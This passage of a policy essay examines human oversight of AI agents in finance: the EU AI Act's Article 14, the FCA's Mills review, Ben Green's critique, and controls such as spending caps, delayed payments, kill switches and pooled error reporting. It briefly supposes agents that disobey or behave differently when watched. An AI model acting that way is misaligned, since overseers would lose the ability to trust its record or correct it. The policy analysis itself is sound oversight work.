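Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including AI used for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system. Another article requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

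Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. For some systems, it could be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

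The Act's high-risk list also differs considerably from the firms' own. Firms keep the tightest control over trades, payments and changes to live systems, but the Act's list does not include trading or ordinary payments. The legislators mostly chose uses that can harm a person's health, safety or rights, whether or not the firm would lose money. That makes sense if the aim is to address harm to others, but it also means that firms' behaviour supports Article 14 less than people who cite that behaviour might hope.

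Nobody has yet seen how the article works in practice. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards on how to comply were running late, and EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product. The standards will matter a great deal because the text leaves the meaning of "effectively" open. Mitchell and colleagues object that frameworks like the Act list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

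Mills relies on accountability instead. The review describes five roles for a person working with AI. An operator uses it as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts alongside it. In the third role, the AI recommends and the person decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors an AI that acts within agreed limits. Mills expects many firms to move much closer to the observer role by 2030, but expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

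None of the review's seven main recommendations would make human approval compulsory. Mills considers the current framework sound, including the regime that holds named senior managers responsible for what their part of a firm does. The FCA would monitor the shift towards autonomous models and adapt its rules if necessary. To address herding, it would also get its own AI tools to spot problems that spread across firms. The FCA's board has not yet decided how much of this to adopt.

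A senior manager who faces a fine for her AI agent's mistakes has good reason to keep a human reviewer where one helps and to remove the reviewer where one doesn't. But, as Mills acknowledges, accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms depend on outside suppliers, and a regulator can't hold the right manager to account if the firm doesn't know who that is. In the survey Pogorelec describes, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had created confusion about who owns a decision.

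Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, is more sceptical of human oversight than either. He studied 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them and, worse, that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, then leave front-line staff to take the blame.

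Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case. An agency that lacked this evidence would have to give up the algorithm rather than run it without an overseer.

This directly challenges the argument from practice, which treats firms' spending on human approval as a sign that it works. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions can put people in prison, and a public review of every refund agent would be absurd. But a regulator could adopt Green's demand for evidence without the rest of the proposal. A travel company that relied on human approval to satisfy the law would then have to show how many errors its reviewers catch.

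### Alternatives to approving everything

A rule could require approval only for irreversible actions. For the refund agent, only the payment would need approval. The travel company would then need 4,000 approvals a month instead of 16,000, and its reviewer would have four times as long for each. Anthropic's usage study classed fewer than one agent action in 100 as irreversible, so most work could go ahead without approval.

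Defining the category is the hard part. A bond sale is reversible in that the fund can buy the bonds back, though perhaps at a much worse price. If the rule exempts small payments, an agent can split a large payment into small ones, so the rule should count the total paid to each customer.

Another way is to make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests using financial infrastructure as chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. A payment network could, for instance, hold agents' payments for a day. The travel company could then cancel a mistaken refund that it noticed the same afternoon. Honest customers would get their money a day later, which is probably no longer than many of them wait for a reviewer now.

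Live monitoring suits fast work better, provided that someone can stop the agent. Suppose a faulty agent pays a £2,000 refund every ten seconds. If the employee watching it takes five minutes to notice and shut it down, it will have made 30 payments worth £60,000. An automatic limit of £10,000 per hour would stop it after five payments, and the employee could then decide without rushing whether to restart it. The limit works against disobedience as well as mistakes, as long as the agent can't change it. Since only about half of the British firms reported ongoing monitoring, many firms would have to do more to comply with a rule of this kind than to add another approval form.

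Stopping agents across a whole market is harder. Agents buy as well as sell, so a regulator who halted all of them in a crash could remove buyers the market needed. To halt only the faulty ones, the regulator would have to know which system placed each order. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee said financial institutions will need to establish this, along with whom the agent represented and what authority it had. A kill switch for faulty agents would therefore depend on an identity requirement, which would be cheaper than the switch itself.

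A third option is to require approval at first and relax the requirement as evidence comes in, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions. More evidence is needed when errors also harm people outside the firm. The 900 error-free cases that would satisfy the travel company are too few if £18,000 of each loss falls on customers, because the threshold is then one error in 3,000 and the trial needs about 9,000 error-free cases. If the reviewer catches only 60 per cent of errors, some cases that appear error-free are not, and the number needed rises to about 15,000. At 4,000 cases a month, the trial then takes nearly four months instead of a week.

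If a supplier replaced its model every three months, the trial would restart before it had finished. Fifty companies that used the same model for similar cases could avoid this by pooling their results, and would reach 15,000 cases in a couple of days. Pooling works only if the companies count errors in the same way. A good record also proves less about an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching, so the spending limits and random audits should stay after companies remove the approval step.

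To pool results, firms would have to publish them or at least give them to a regulator. They would have to report both the override rate, which is the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers reject, and their reviewers' results on planted errors. If reviewers at two companies each correctly reject 0.1 per cent of refunds, but catch 60 per cent of errors at one and 5 per cent at the other, the first company's agent gets about 0.17 per cent of refunds wrong and the second's gets 2 per cent wrong.

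Incident rates have the opposite problem, because the firms that look hardest for incidents will report the most. If customers and journalists treat every report as a scandal, firms will stop looking. They would be less tempted to stop if they reported confidentially to a regulator, which then published totals for each kind of task and model. In Britain, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) already sets out examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes, and the regulator could add numbers to them.

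Small firms would struggle with some of this. A company with 200 refunds a month might wait years to see enough errors to calculate a meaningful error rate, and planting false refunds would take a noticeable share of its reviewer's time. A regulator could exempt such firms from publishing and let them rely on the pooled figures for the model they use, if they cap what the agent can spend.
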